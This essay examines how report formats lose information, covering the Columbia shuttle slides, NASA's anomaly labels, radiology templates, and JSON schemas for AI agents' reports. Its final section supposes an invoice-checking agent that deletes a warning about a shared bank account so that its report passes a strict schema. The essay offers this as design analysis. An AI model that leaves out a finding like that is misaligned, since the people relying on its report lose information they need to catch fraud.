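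Before shuttles flew again, the Return to Flight Task Group (2005) checked how NASA had carried out the Board's recommendations. If its members were still receiving decks in place of reports, the problem with the Columbia slide went beyond one hurried team. But both groups based their verdict on experience of bad decks, not on a controlled comparison. The Board also emphasized slides less than Tufte did, and none of its 29 findings about decisions during the flight mentions them.

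Seven of the Task Group's 26 members added an annex to its final report, in which they blamed poor leadership for persistent cultural problems and an erosion of engineering rigor (Harwood 2005, *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*). They also wrote that the group's assessments, taken one at a time, might leave an impression of accomplishment that did not give a comprehensive picture (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*). This second complaint is about a report format, though not about slides. A reader who goes down a list of recommendations, each with its own verdict, can miss a weakness common to all of them.

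Tufte also gave NASA's risk analysts a rough estimate, based on his judgment, that failures of engineering analysis on the ground accounted for about 1.3 of the two shuttle losses in 113 flights. He told them that their risk model left such failures out. The estimate covers everything from choosing the wrong model to making the wrong decision, so the layout of a slide could explain only part of it.

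### Experiments on slide design

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of a slide's design from that of the culture around it. Several have compared the usual topic heading and sub-points with "assertion-evidence" slides, which state a claim in a full-sentence headline and put visual evidence beneath it.

In Garner and Alley's *How the Design of Presentation Slides Affects Audience Comprehension* (2013), 110 engineering students learned about a new topic from either assertion-evidence slides or topic-and-sub-point slides. The assertion-evidence group's essays showed better comprehension and fewer misconceptions. That group also reported less mental effort and remembered more in a later test. The two sets of slides differed on six principles of multimedia design at once, so these gains can't be attributed to the headline alone. In Garner's *High Quality Visual Evidence on Presentation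 Slides May Offset the Negative Effects* (2012), two audiences heard the same recorded talk, and 48 people saw it with topic-and-sub-point slides. The results suggest that good visual evidence may make up for phrase headings and redundant text.

Another experiment, *Slide Structure Can Influence the Presenter's Understanding*, is closer to the situation of the Boeing engineers because its participants made slides. Fifty-nine had to make assertion-evidence slides, and 61 chose their own structure, which for more than 80 percent was topics and subtopics. In a surprise test within 24 hours, the assertion-evidence group showed a better understanding of the content (p < 0.05). This gives some support to Ralph Roe's remark that writing at length adds rigor, since both concern how a format affects the writer's own thinking. The assertion-evidence group may also have done better because an unfamiliar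 structure made them work harder, whatever its merits.

These results transfer poorly to the Columbia slide. Its title, "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", has a subject and a verb and makes a claim, so it was already close to a sentence headline. The claim was misleading, and a design that helps an audience understand and remember a headline would have helped managers understand and remember this one. The experiments also measured how well students understood material, but a manager can understand a caveat and still decide that it doesn't matter.

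### Format as a cause

The slide could most plausibly have affected events on 29 January, when William Readdy, NASA's head of space flight, discussed an offer of military images with a safety official. Readdy said that NASA would accept the offer, but only if taking the images did not interfere with anything else, because the Mission Management Team had concluded that there was no safety-of-flight issue. That conclusion rested on a briefing that drew on the engineers' deck.

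A better slide could have changed Readdy's answer only by changing McCormack's summary and then Ham's mind. It could plausibly have changed the summary, because a title such as "Our model has never been tested on foam this large" would have been hard to leave out and hard to reconcile with "official evaluation tool". It was much less likely to change Ham's mind, given what she did with Austin's e-mail. Even if it had, images ordered on 29 January would have come too late for Atlantis, on the timetable in NASA's own study.

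The slide was therefore at most a minor cause of the decision to do nothing, and no evidence shows that a different one would have saved the crew. The case shows more about what happens when people pass a finding upward in steps. The engineers wrote the caveat down and said it aloud, but it was still lost in a conversation that allowed only two answers. Managers favored one of those answers from the start because they already believed that foam strikes were not a safety-of-flight issue, and a formal review before the previous shuttle flight had reinforced that belief.

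## The foam strikes that NASA's tracking categories left out

Three months before foam hit Columbia, a piece from the same part of the external tank hit a booster rocket on another shuttle flight, STS-112. Managers discussed it at the readiness review for the next flight, STS-113, and decided it was safe to keep flying. Columbia's flight, STS-107, had been delayed until after those two, and the documents for its readiness review don't mention the foam loss. A better slide could not have helped, because managers had put the loss in a category that kept it off the agenda, so nobody had to make a slide about it.

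### The labels and the database

NASA classified problems in flight partly by whether they had happened before. An unfamiliar event was "out-of-family". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board defined an "in-family" problem as one that NASA had already experienced, analyzed and understood. Managers could also approve a departure from the limits as in-family if it had happened before. Each foam strike therefore made the next one seem more ordinary. The design requirement was much stricter and allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank except through normal erosion by heat.

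Inspectors counted 308 hits on Columbia after STS-87 in 1997, enough for NASA to call the damage out-of-family. Engineers changed the foam over the next nine flights until managers judged the shedding "acceptable". The Board noted that these changes had only returned the shedding to the level NASA was used to.

The Program Requirements Control Board, a management committee, could formally label an event an "In-Flight Anomaly." A particular NASA organization then had to fix the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. In this report's terms, the label turned an anomaly into a blocker. Managers did not always enforce this requirement. STS-45 flew in 1992 before anyone had closed the foam anomaly from STS-42, and the one from STS-87 stayed open through nine flights.

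NASA's Problem Reporting and Corrective Action database was supposed to record every failure to meet a requirement, but the only foam strikes it included were those that managers had declared In-Flight Anomalies. The Board wrote that this "masks the full extent of the foam debris trends".

### Seven losses from one ramp

The foam that hit Columbia came from the left bipod ramp, near the struts that join the orbiter to the tank. The Board found seven flights on which that ramp had lost foam.

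| Flight | Date | Foam missing from the ramp area | How NASA classified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after repairs to the orbiter's tiles |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | Edge of a 28-inch hole in the neighboring foam | In-Flight Anomaly, closed after engineers added vent holes |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Two In-Flight Anomalies, closed on different grounds |
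| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None, because nobody noticed |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | "Action" |
| STS-107 | January 2003 | The piece that hit Columbia | In-Flight Anomaly |

Before STS-112, NASA had classified every ramp loss it knew about as an anomaly, but the label did not guarantee a good response. After STS-7, managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the tiles, and the closing documents do not mention any fix to the foam that had damaged them.

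### How STS-112 lost its label

Thirty-three seconds after Atlantis lifted off on STS-112, ground cameras filmed an object falling from the tank and hitting the ring that attaches one of the boosters. It left a gouge about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in the ring's insulation. The crew's photographs of the discarded tank showed that a corner of the ramp, about 240 cubic inches of foam, was missing. That is 80 times the volume of the largest foam piece in the Crater tests.

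After the flight, the engineers who study launch film recommended that managers declare an In-Flight Anomaly. The committee, chaired by shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore and attended by Linda Ham, decided against it. Dittemore instead gave the External Tank Project an "action" to find the root cause and propose a correction.

Managers still ordered engineers to explore redesigns that would reduce or eliminate the shedding, Spaceflight Now reported. The task was much the same as it would have been if managers had declared an anomaly with a constraint on flight, but without that constraint the shuttle could keep flying while the engineers worked. The committee first set a deadline of 5 December, after STS-113's planned launch on 10 November, and later moved the deadline past the end of Columbia's flight.

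The Board suggested two reasons for the break with precedent. Managers had grown used to foam loss, and they were under pressure to keep to the schedule. STS-113 had to bring home a space station crew that would pass its 180-day limit in orbit if the launch slipped beyond early December, and NASA had committed to launching a major part of the station on 19 February 2004. The Board could not show that either reason decided the matter. Still, managers with a tight schedule have a reason to withhold a label that can ground the fleet. Because the same label controlled entry to the database, withholding it also kept the event out of the record.

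### The STS-113 readiness review

On 31 October 2002, Jerry Smelser, who managed the External Tank Project, presented two slides about the loss at the readiness review for STS-113. He reported that foam loss had "never been a 'Safety of Flight' issue" and that more than 100 tanks had flown with only three documented cases of significant loss from a bipod ramp. His reasons for flying included the experience of the workers who applied the foam and the incorrect claim that nobody had changed the ramp's design. He wrote that the probability of a loss was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The Board pointed out that he could just as accurately have said that the probability was as high as before.

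NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same area. It used the 61 flights after the STS-50 loss, which left out all three losses that had received the label. It also treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, though nobody had ever seen the right one do so. One loss in 122 ramps gives a 99.2 percent chance of no loss, which is probably how the office got its figure. But those 61 flights included STS-52 and STS-62, whose losses nobody had noticed. With those added, the left ramp had lost foam on three of 61 flights, or about 5 percent, and many of the 61 had no usable pictures.

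The reviewers objected to Smelser's wording. An engineering manager later wrote in an e-mail that the tank project had been "severely wire brushed", or sharply criticized, for it. Participants at the meeting agreed to call foam loss an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue".

Neither term fit, because NASA's definitions of both required that the threat be "known and understood", and an accepted risk also had to arise from circumstances unlikely to recur. Foam had come off the ramp before, and the tank project still had an open action to find out why. The reviewers replaced an overconfident phrase with one that also implied someone understood the problem, and they approved the flight on the same evidence.

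### Hazard Report 37

The review also relied on Hazard Report 37, NASA's existing analysis of the danger from debris. Managers used such reports to weigh risks and justify flights. After STS-50 in 1992, NASA's Integration Office, which dealt with how parts of the shuttle affected one another, recorded in the report that the damage had been shallow and that "inadequate venting" of trapped gas had caused the foam to fail. The office classed the risk as accepted.

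Ten years later nobody had updated the report to account for STS-112, and no rule required it. NASA had a process for revising a hazard analysis when engineers changed a design or replaced a component, but not when an anomaly occurred. During Columbia's flight, Dittemore recalled in an e-mail that Smelser had to tell the review that "the hazard report had not changed and that the risk had not changed". Since an anomaly did not trigger a revision, the unchanged report was not evidence that the risk was unchanged.

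The Board called the report "ineffectual as a decision aid" and noted that nobody at the review had challenged its validity. It also found that many hazard reports relied on phrases such as "believed" or on the experience of earlier flights. An update would have made engineers consider why the foam came off and what it could do to the orbiter's heat shield. They might still have reached the same conclusion as the rest of the program, but they would have had to defend it with evidence from after 1992.

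### Missing from the STS-107 review

By Columbia's readiness review, the tank project still hadn't explained the STS-112 foam loss. STS-113 had flown since, but it launched at night and nobody got images of its tank, so its safe return didn't show whether the ramp had shed foam again. Program rules didn't require managers to discuss the STS-112 loss at the review, because it was classified as an action and not an In-Flight Anomaly. The Board thought they should have discussed it anyway, since the action was open and its deadline had slipped.

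Five days into Columbia's flight, Ham looked up the reasoning from the STS-113 review. "Rationale was lousy then and still is", she wrote to Dittemore. Both had attended that review without questioning the reasoning. She was now mainly concerned about the next flight, STS-114, which she was helping to prepare and which would need its own justification. The anomaly process encouraged that focus because its deadline was always the next launch. It required managers to ask whether a strike would delay the next shuttle, but the answer did not tell them whether the shuttle already in orbit was safe.

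The out-of-family label did not work as intended for Columbia's strike either. A contractor's engineering manager initially classified the strike as out-of-family. Under standing procedures, the engineers analyzing the damage should have become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and a clear link to program managers. Instead they became the Debris Assessment Team, which the Board described as in "a kind of organizational limbo". By 22 January someone had told a safety official at NASA's Johnson Space Center that the strike was in-family.

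### "Rolled-up" information

The Board criticized the slides for losing detail and saw the same loss elsewhere at NASA, with STS-112 as an extreme example. It wrote that people "roll up" information as it rises through the organization, so weak signals also drop out of memos and problem-tracking systems, and that repeating a conclusion often enough can turn a problem into a non-problem.

This explains the STS-113 review better than it explains why nobody raised the STS-112 foam loss at the next review, Columbia's. At STS-113, Smelser's claim that foam had never been a safety-of-flight issue summarized earlier decisions. His slides left out the weak reasons behind some of those decisions, such as closing an anomaly because the tiles were repaired. But Dittemore and Ham already knew about the STS-112 loss by the time of Columbia's review, so it had not been dropped from summaries before reaching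 them. The rules did not require anyone to raise it again.

### What later readers could count

By withholding the label for one flight, the committee also affected what anyone who later searched the database for foam strikes would find. If all the earlier anomalies were in the database, a search for ramp losses in December 2002 would have found at most STS-7, STS-32R and STS-50. It would have missed STS-112, the most recent and most relevant case. The results would not have shown this gap, because the database had no entry for a strike that managers had considered and decided not to label.

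The label accounts for only part of the undercount. The losses on STS-52 and STS-62 were missing because nobody had looked closely enough at the film until the Board ordered a search of the old images. In Smelser's figure of three in more than 100, flights with no usable picture of the ramp were also counted as flights without a loss. The Board divided the seven known losses by the 72 flights with adequate images and got a rate of about 10 percent. The seven included Columbia's own loss, but without that flight the rate would still have been over 8 percent, or six losses in 71 flights.

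A low count can also make managers think a problem is rare and harmless, so they are less likely to label the next case an anomaly. Smelser cited the rarity of ramp losses as a reason to keep flying. It is impossible to say whether the low count affected how STS-112 was labeled, since the committee may have been thinking mainly about the schedule.

But NASA also had sources outside the database. Inspectors counted the dents after each landing, and in 1997 engineers used such counts to compare STS-87 with 71 similar flights. Someone willing to go back to the inspection reports could have found much of the trend. The Board complained that NASA had plenty of data in separate databases and no convenient way to combine them.

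Labeling a strike an In-Flight Anomaly also did not ensure that people remembered it. In 1988, debris from a booster hit Atlantis on STS-27R and left 707 dents and a missing tile. The mission's commander later said that hot gas might have burned through the hull at that spot if not for a thick aluminum plate beneath the tile. Managers declared In-Flight Anomalies and closed them before the next flight's review, after NASA had adopted a better material for the booster's nose. When foam hit Columbia 14 years later, managers did not treat the 1988 near miss as a warning.

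### A list too long to use

NASA's Critical Items List had the opposite problem. According to the Board, it tracked 5,396 hazards, 4,222 of them classed as "Criticality 1/1R", which meant a failure would destroy the orbiter and kill the crew. When engineers could not redesign or replace a critical component, NASA granted a waiver so that the shuttle could fly with it. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222, and more than 36 percent of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

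The heat shield was on this list, so NASA had a record of the danger to Columbia. But 78 percent of the entries were in the most serious class, so the classification gave managers very little help in deciding where to look first. The list also covered the shuttle one component at a time, while a foam strike involves two, the tank that sheds the foam and the orbiter it hits. From 2001, the shuttle program no longer required Boeing to analyze hazards across the whole vehicle.

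A more useful ranking was possible. In 1990 Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback estimated that each flight had about a one in 1,000 chance of losing the orbiter through tile failure, and attributed 85 percent of that risk to 15 percent of the tile area. Their data were limited, and the Board cautioned that the true risk might differ, but managers could have used such an analysis to decide which tiles to protect first. NASA wrote to thank them but, in the Board's view, never made full use of the work.

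Recording every strike in the anomaly database would have created another list like this one. Orbiters came back with an average of 143 dents, or about 16,000 over 113 flights. The Board instead recommended that an independent engineering authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, decide what counts as an anomalous event and analyze the trends. That authority would have less reason to withhold the label, but it could still misjudge a strike. Unless it also recorded the events it rejected, nobody could later count them and find the mistake.

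## Radiology templates compared with free dictation

Radiologists can report on the same scans twice, once in free prose and once on a template, so radiology allows a controlled comparison of formats, which an accident like Columbia's does not. Researchers have compared the two many times, but few of their studies changed only the format.

### What a structured report is

Traditionally, a radiologist dictates a report in whatever order and words seem right. In a structured report, software helps arrange the content. *Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021) distinguishes two levels of structure. At the looser level, the radiologist fills in a template or checklist with a heading for each organ or feature. At the stricter level, the radiologist picks answers from menus or clicks through a decision tree, and the software may build the sentences. An agreed vocabulary,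 such as a standard scale for scoring prostate lesions, is separate because it changes the report's words, not its form.

The idea of structured radiology reports dates to the 1920s. According to *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology* (Pinto dos Santos, Kotter and colleagues, 2023), a European Society of Radiology policy paper, the Detroit radiologist Preston Hickey noticed then that reports varied too much in language and style for anyone to analyze together. In one survey, most referring doctors said they preferred itemized reports, while radiologists were evenly split. Templates also make it easier to supply data to disease registries and, in the United States, to get paid. A hospital there can bill for a "complete" abdominal ultrasound only if the report mentions the aorta and the inferior vena cava, the large vein beside it.

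Adoption has nevertheless been slow. Sweden has a template for rectal cancer, but radiologists there still dictate most rectal cancer reports as free text. One reason is that most available software makes radiologists look at the form instead of the images.

### The one randomized comparison

Nobel and colleagues screened 8,561 articles published up to August 2020 and included 63. Only two reached their highest grade of evidence, and both came from one study, which Johnson and colleagues published in 2009 and 2010. The study used brain MRI scans of patients with possible strokes and compared free text with a point-and-click system that built sentences from the radiologist's choices. It combined two cohorts with a randomized design, and only the method of reporting varied.

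Nobel and colleagues report that the software did not improve the accuracy or completeness of the reports, and that attending physicians did not find them clearer. "Did not improve" could mean either no change or a decline, so this result does not show that the software made reports worse. The researchers also warn against generalizing from one system. Clicking through options may suit a simple task, such as describing a thyroid nodule, better than a complicated one, such as describing a brain tumor.

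Most of the other papers found that structured reports were better, but they changed several things at once. Typically, a group of experts agreed on what a report should contain, then put their list into a template. The radiologists who used the template therefore got the experts' advice along with the new form, and sometimes the same experts scored the results. E-mailing everyone the list might have worked just as well. Nobel and colleagues suspect that much of the apparent benefit comes from agreeing on the content, and that the template mainly makes people stick to the agreement. None of the 63 papers compared one kind of structured report with another.

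### Completeness on listed items

The case for templates is strongest in cancer staging, where a surgeon needs the same facts about every patient. Among the studies that Nobel and colleagues tabulated, a template for pancreatic cancer significantly reduced the number of features missing from CT reports, and several templates for rectal cancer led to better or more complete MRI reports. In one of the rectal cancer studies, though, 30 percent of reports were still unsatisfactory.

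Studies outside cancer staging show similar gains. In the table below, the bowel disease figures come from the systematic review *Structured Versus Non‐Structured Reporting of Inflammatory Bowel Disease Imaging*, the student figures from *Impact of structured reporting on developing head and neck ultrasound skills*, and the figures for the ten ultrasound cases from *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies*.

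| Examinations | Reports | Measure | Template | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MRI scans, bowel disease | 75 in each format | Average number of 15 listed features | 14.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 CT scans, bowel disease | 270 in each format | Average number of 15 listed features | 14.6 | 8.2 |
| 50 CT and 30 MRI scans, bowel disease | 80 in each format | Reports with all 11 essential features | 77 | 40 |
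| Ultrasound images of three common conditions | 58 medical students, both formats | Completeness | 97.7% | 53.5% |
| Ten ultrasound cases | Both formats | Completeness | 72.4% | 20.5% |

These differences are large, but a form with a box for each of 15 features will produce reports that mention about 15 features. Such scores are evidence that people fill in the boxes, not that they see more on the scan. In the study of 30 CT scans, the template had minimal impact on accuracy, according to Nobel and colleagues. In the ten ultrasound cases, accuracy was 77.3 percent with the template and 12.5 percent without it, but the second figure is so low that the scorers probably counted missing details as inaccurate ones.

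Some comparisons changed the reporter as well as the format. In *Structured reporting of dental panoramic images in a hospital-based radiology setting*, which covered 50 dental X-rays, 3 percent of the structured reports and 96 percent of the narrative ones omitted key features. But a dentist wrote the structured reports and radiologists wrote the narrative ones, and a dentist would know better what other dentists need.

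There is some evidence that structured reports are more accurate. In *Impact of Structured Reporting of Lower Extremity CT Angiography on Report Quality*, two supervising radiologists judged trainees' reports on leg arteries to be more factually accurate when structured, and spent less time correcting them. A more complete or readable report may still make no difference to the patient. In *Structured reporting of B-mode, color Doppler, and CEUS in testicular tumor assessment*, urologists found structured reports easier to read but made comparable clinical decisions with either format.

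### Findings that nobody requested

The completeness scores in the table don't measure whether a template makes radiologists overlook findings it doesn't list. There is much less evidence on that question, and how to read it depends on what counts as "unrequested". For example, a doctor may order a scan to look for appendicitis, and the radiologist may notice a lump on the adrenal gland. The doctor did not ask about the adrenal glands, but a template with a heading for them would prompt the radiologist to describe them.

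Templates seem to help with findings of this kind. *Accuracy of Outsourced Radiology Reports in Emergency Surgical Care* compared 43 structured and 149 free-text reports on abdominal CT scans. The structured reports were more likely to cover most abdominal structures and incidental findings, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. The odds that a report commented on the spleen, the adrenal glands, or the bones and soft tissues were eight to nine times higher for structured reports. The hospital's own radiologists wrote 77 percent of the structured reports and 54 percent of the free-text ones, so some of the difference may come from who wrote the reports.

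Two studies in Nobel and colleagues' table found that a checklist or template improved reports. With a checklist for CT scans of the neck after an injury, trainees missed fewer findings other than fractures, but as many fractures as before. They were presumably looking for fractures anyway, so the checklist helped with what they might have forgotten. In the other study, a template with menus for describing incidental lung nodules improved both documentation and follow-up, but few radiologists used it.

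*Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* (Bink, Benner and colleagues, 2018) compared template and free-text reports for 60 patients with newly found brain tumors. An experienced neuroradiologist filled in the template without seeing the clinical information or the earlier reports. A trainee and a consultant had written the free-text reports in routine practice. The template had 17 items about the tumor and four about other things, such as blood vessels and brain volume. The free-text reports often skipped these four. Eighty-five percent did not mention brain volume, and 60 percent did not mention the vessels.

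The neuroradiologist with the template, however, missed three abnormalities that the free-text reports contained: a small benign tumor on a nerve near the ear, an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) and a small stroke. The comparison of omissions therefore makes the template look better than it was. It counted a free-text report that didn't mention normal vessels as incomplete and a template report that missed an aneurysm as one discrepancy, although these are very different errors for a patient.

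The template had fields for tumors, for vessels and for the MRI signal that reveals a fresh stroke, so a lack of fields doesn't explain the three misses. Bink and colleagues suggest that a checklist changes how a radiologist looks at a scan, because filling it in is an extra mental task that can disturb an expert's routine, and the work may feel finished once the list is complete. That is plausible, but the template reader also worked alone and without clinical information, while the other reports came from two readers who could work together. The template reader had also helped design the template and judged the comparison.

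The template had no field for the texture of the tumor, and the free-text reports described dead tissue, cysts and solid areas more clearly. Bink and colleagues planned to add fields for these, which would solve the texture problem but not address the aneurysm.

In 2023 Pinto dos Santos and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet studied scientifically how templates affect where radiologists look. They thought a template might guide trainees through an image systematically, or might narrow a radiologist's attention to the listed items and weaken critical thinking over time. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) tracked readers' eye movements as they reported chest X-rays in free text, on a structured form, and on a structured form prefilled by AI. With both structured forms, their gaze clustered on the central and lower parts of the lungs, and they found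 the work less mentally demanding. The clustering is consistent with narrowed attention, but it does not show that anyone missed a finding. The readers' experience predicted how they fixed their gaze better than the form did.

### Language models that fill in the template

Radiologists could avoid the distraction of a form by dictating freely and having a language model sort the text into a template afterwards. Anything the model left out would still be in the dictation, so the loss would be easier to measure.

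*Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (Hartsock, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorted the sentences of 638 CT reports by 15 radiologists into sections for organs or body regions, without rewriting them. About 600 hand-written search patterns placed 83 percent of the 22,270 sentences, and two language models handled most of the rest. Only seven sentences fitted no section, and all seven were stray headings.

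No medical observation seemed too unusual for the template, which had an "Other" section for the chest and another for the abdomen and pelvis to hold sentences that belonged to no listed organ. The number seven measures how well the whole form worked, including these two sections. Measuring how much the named organs failed to cover would require counting the sentences under "Other".

Two radiologists checked 45 of the restructured reports and agreed that the system had not left out anything clinically important or invented anything. They agreed that 31 were correctly sorted and two were not, and disagreed about the other 12, mostly over borderline placements. Both thought the new version was better than the original in only one case, a report that had not been organized by organ. Moving sentences into a standard template did little to help human readers when the report already had some order.

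In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) provide the count missing from the CT study. To train an image model, they used a language model to sort German chest X-ray reports into a schema. The schema has named fields for six kinds of medical device, the heart, the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) and 11 kinds of abnormality, plus a free-text field called "other findings" for anything else. The software rejects any field not in the schema, so the language model could not add one when it came across something new.

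In a sample of 200 reports that three trainee radiologists checked, the "other findings" field contained text in 149, or about 75 percent. Drexel and colleagues chose 66 of the reports to make sure that rare items appeared, so the sample was not entirely random, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the figure. In the full archive of 203,602 examinations, what appears to be the same field, called "other mentioned aspects", had text for 74 to 75 percent of the images.

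Two board-certified radiologists designed this schema for one of the most common examinations in medicine, and three in four reports still contained something that did not fit the named fields. Without the extra field, the model would have had to drop that text or force it into a field where it did not belong. The examples from Drexel and colleagues include a raised diaphragm and air trapped under the skin, which a doctor might want to know about, but also artifacts of the way the X-ray was taken. So 75 percent is an upper limit on how often an anomaly would have been lost, and the true rate could be much lower.

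The image model learned only from the 19 named fields. Whatever the language model put under "other findings" stayed in the record but did not affect the image model's training.

### Known items and rare ones

A named field is most useful when an omission would be ambiguous. If a dictated report does not mention fluid in the lungs (pulmonary edema), the radiologist may have checked and found none, or may not have checked. Drexel and colleagues faced this problem in their training data, where radiologists had mentioned edema for fewer than 1 percent of the images. Their schema had separate codes for "no information" and "normal", but they filled some of the blanks with an invented sentence saying that edema was absent, provided that the report covered most of the other abnormalities. Among the training images with a usable label, the share with edema fell from 63 to 27 percent. Their assumption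 that edema was absent was a reasonable guess, but it would have been unnecessary if radiologists had been required to tick "absent" or "not assessed".

The same method fails for rare findings, because template designers must choose which items get a field, and frequency is the obvious criterion. *TEMPLAR* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this criterion explicitly. Its AI agents build a template from a large collection of reports and keep a field only if enough separate observations support it, "to suppress incidental concepts". This keeps the template short, but it also removes the findings that radiologists see least often, which are the ones a reader is least likely to ask about.

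A report can lose the details that make a finding worrying even when the finding has its own field. Hu and colleagues give the example of a 2.1-centimeter lesion with spiky edges in the upper right lung, which a language model may record as "present". That entry is correct but omits the lesion's size, shape and location. Their system looks for fields where this happens repeatedly and adds instructions to keep the details. This can work only for fields that exist, and only after details have been lost often enough for the system to detect a pattern.

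The Johnson study shows that report formats can be compared in randomized trials, and a similar trial could test directly whether templates hide findings. Radiologists would read scans that each contained one abnormality outside the template, with one group using the template and another dictating freely, and the researchers would count how often each group reported the abnormality. A third group could complete the template and then take a second look for unrequested findings, as Bink and colleagues recommend. A second look might have caught the aneurysm, but it would not have helped with the texture of the tumors unless the form also had a place to record it.

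## How a JSON schema limits an agent's report

The invoice worker's form has no catch-all field like "other findings" in Drexel and colleagues' chest X-ray schema. The form is shown below in JSON Schema, the standard language for describing what a JSON document may contain.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "invoices_checked": { "type": "integer" },
    "errors_found": { "type": "integer" },
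    "result": { "type": "string", "enum": ["pass", "fail"] }
  },
  "required": ["invoices_checked", "errors_found", "result"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The "properties" part names three fields and gives each a type. The two counts must be whole numbers, so the worker can't enter "200, four partly illegible". The word "enum" makes the result a closed-list field, which accepts only values from a fixed list. All three fields are required, so a worker that can't decide between "pass" and "fail" must still pick one, even if that means inventing an answer. The last line excludes any field the schema doesn't name, which JSON Schema would otherwise permit.

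The order of the fields matters when a language model writes the report, because the model writes them one after another and bases each on the text before it. If "result" comes first, the model commits to a verdict and might then write counts to match. Putting "result" last makes the model write the counts before the verdict. The validator, the software that checks a report against the schema, accepts either order.

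For the batch with the shared bank account, this report is valid:

```json
{ "invoices_checked": 200, "errors_found": 0, "result": "pass" }
```

This more informative one is not:

```json
{
  "invoices_checked": 200,
  "errors_found": 0,
  "result": "pass",
  "remarks": "Three unconnected suppliers list the same bank account."
}
```

The validator rejects the longer report because it has a field named "remarks", whatever that field contains. Agent systems often return the error to the agent and ask it to try again, and the easiest way to produce a valid report is to delete the remark.

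The schema does leave one way to stop the payment. The worker could enter 200, 0 and "fail", which is valid because the schema doesn't require the result to match the number of errors. But the report would then contradict itself without explanation, and the orchestrator might reasonably assume the worker had made a mistake.

### Constrained decoding

A validator checks a report after it is finished, but constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing, so the model never produces an invalid report.

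1. Software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next at each point in the report. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a page of developer documentation, this happens the first time a developer uses a schema, and the company keeps the grammar for 24 hours after its last use.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as it does when writing freely.
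3. The software works out which tokens could continue a valid report and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Engineers call this masking.
4. The software scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and picks a token.
5. The grammar advances to the next position, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the report is complete.

In step 4, each allowed token's new probability is its old probability divided by the total for all allowed tokens. Suppose the invoice worker has reached the "result" field and each possible answer is a single token. The model gives "pass" 60 percent, "fail" 5 percent, and other words, such as "pending" or "review", the remaining 35 percent. After masking, "pass" has 60/65, or about 92 percent, and "fail" has the rest. If the worker then outputs "pass", the orchestrator receives the same result as if the model had given "pass" 100 percent from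 the start.

Once the model has written "pass" and the closing quotation mark, it can add only spaces or the closing brace. A remark about the bank account would have to start with a comma and a new field name, but masking has set the comma's probability to zero, however high it was before.

If a validator rejects a report because it has a "remarks" field, the rejected version may stay in a log, where an engineer could find the warning later. Constrained decoding prevents the model from generating that field, so there is no rejected version to log.

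Inside a free-text field, by contrast, the grammar allows almost any token. If the schema had a "remarks" field, or even a one-sentence summary meant for something else, the model could mention the bank account there. But Anthropic's version of JSON Schema doesn't support minimum lengths for text, so the model could return an empty string even if "remarks" were a required field.

Developers use constrained decoding because models that are only told to follow a schema often break it. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on schemas from public sources, and GPT-4o produced valid output only 61 percent of the time. The schemas averaged about 36,000 characters, and some tests involved deliberately awkward text, so GPT-4o would probably manage the invoice form without constrained decoding.

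Lu and colleagues also trained small models to follow schemas, with a reward based partly on how much of the output was valid. One model's score rose from 36 to 80 percent. Without a mask, such a model could still add a "remarks" field, but the training would presumably discourage it, since a field that the schema forbids makes the output invalid.

### What the providers' documentation allows

Designers can't solve this by omitting the line that excludes extra fields, because Anthropic's service returns an error for any schema that permits them. The software developer Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, noted the same rule when OpenAI introduced its version in August 2024, along with a stricter one that every field must be required. The examples in OpenAI's current guide follow both rules, as does the advice in *Structured outputs*, the documentation from Parallel, another company whose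 service accepts requests in OpenAI's format. With Anthropic or OpenAI, a report can therefore contain an unforeseen remark only if the designer included a field that can hold it.

Anthropic permits optional fields, but the model writes them after all the required ones, wherever the designer put them. In the company's example, an optional "notes" field listed first in the schema comes out third, after the required name and e-mail address. If a designer put an optional "observations" field at the top of the invoice form so that the worker would record anything odd before reaching a verdict, the worker would still write the verdict first. Anthropic advises developers who care about the order to make every field required.

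The guarantees concern the shape of a report. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* says developers needn't worry about a missing required field or a value outside a closed list. Anthropic makes one small exception for closed lists, because its models may change the capitalization of a listed value. If the list contains "Needs review", for example, the model might return "Needs Review" without any error, and software that looked for an exact match would miss the flag.

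Both companies also make an exception for safety. If a model refuses an unsafe request, the refusal replaces the report. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate refusal value that a developer's software can detect, and Anthropic gives "refusal" as the reason the response stopped. Neither signal helps a worker that finds a shared bank account, because it has no unsafe request to refuse. A report can also break the schema by reaching the length limit before it is complete, but that doesn't give the worker a place for a remark either.

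An agent can say more if it reports through a tool call, in which a model fills in the inputs of a function that software then runs. Willison pointed out that a model can write ordinary text alongside a function call, whereas OpenAI's structured response contains only the JSON. The invoice worker could therefore submit its three fields and add a sentence about the bank account. That sentence would reach the orchestrator only if the developer's software passed on the text as well as the inputs.

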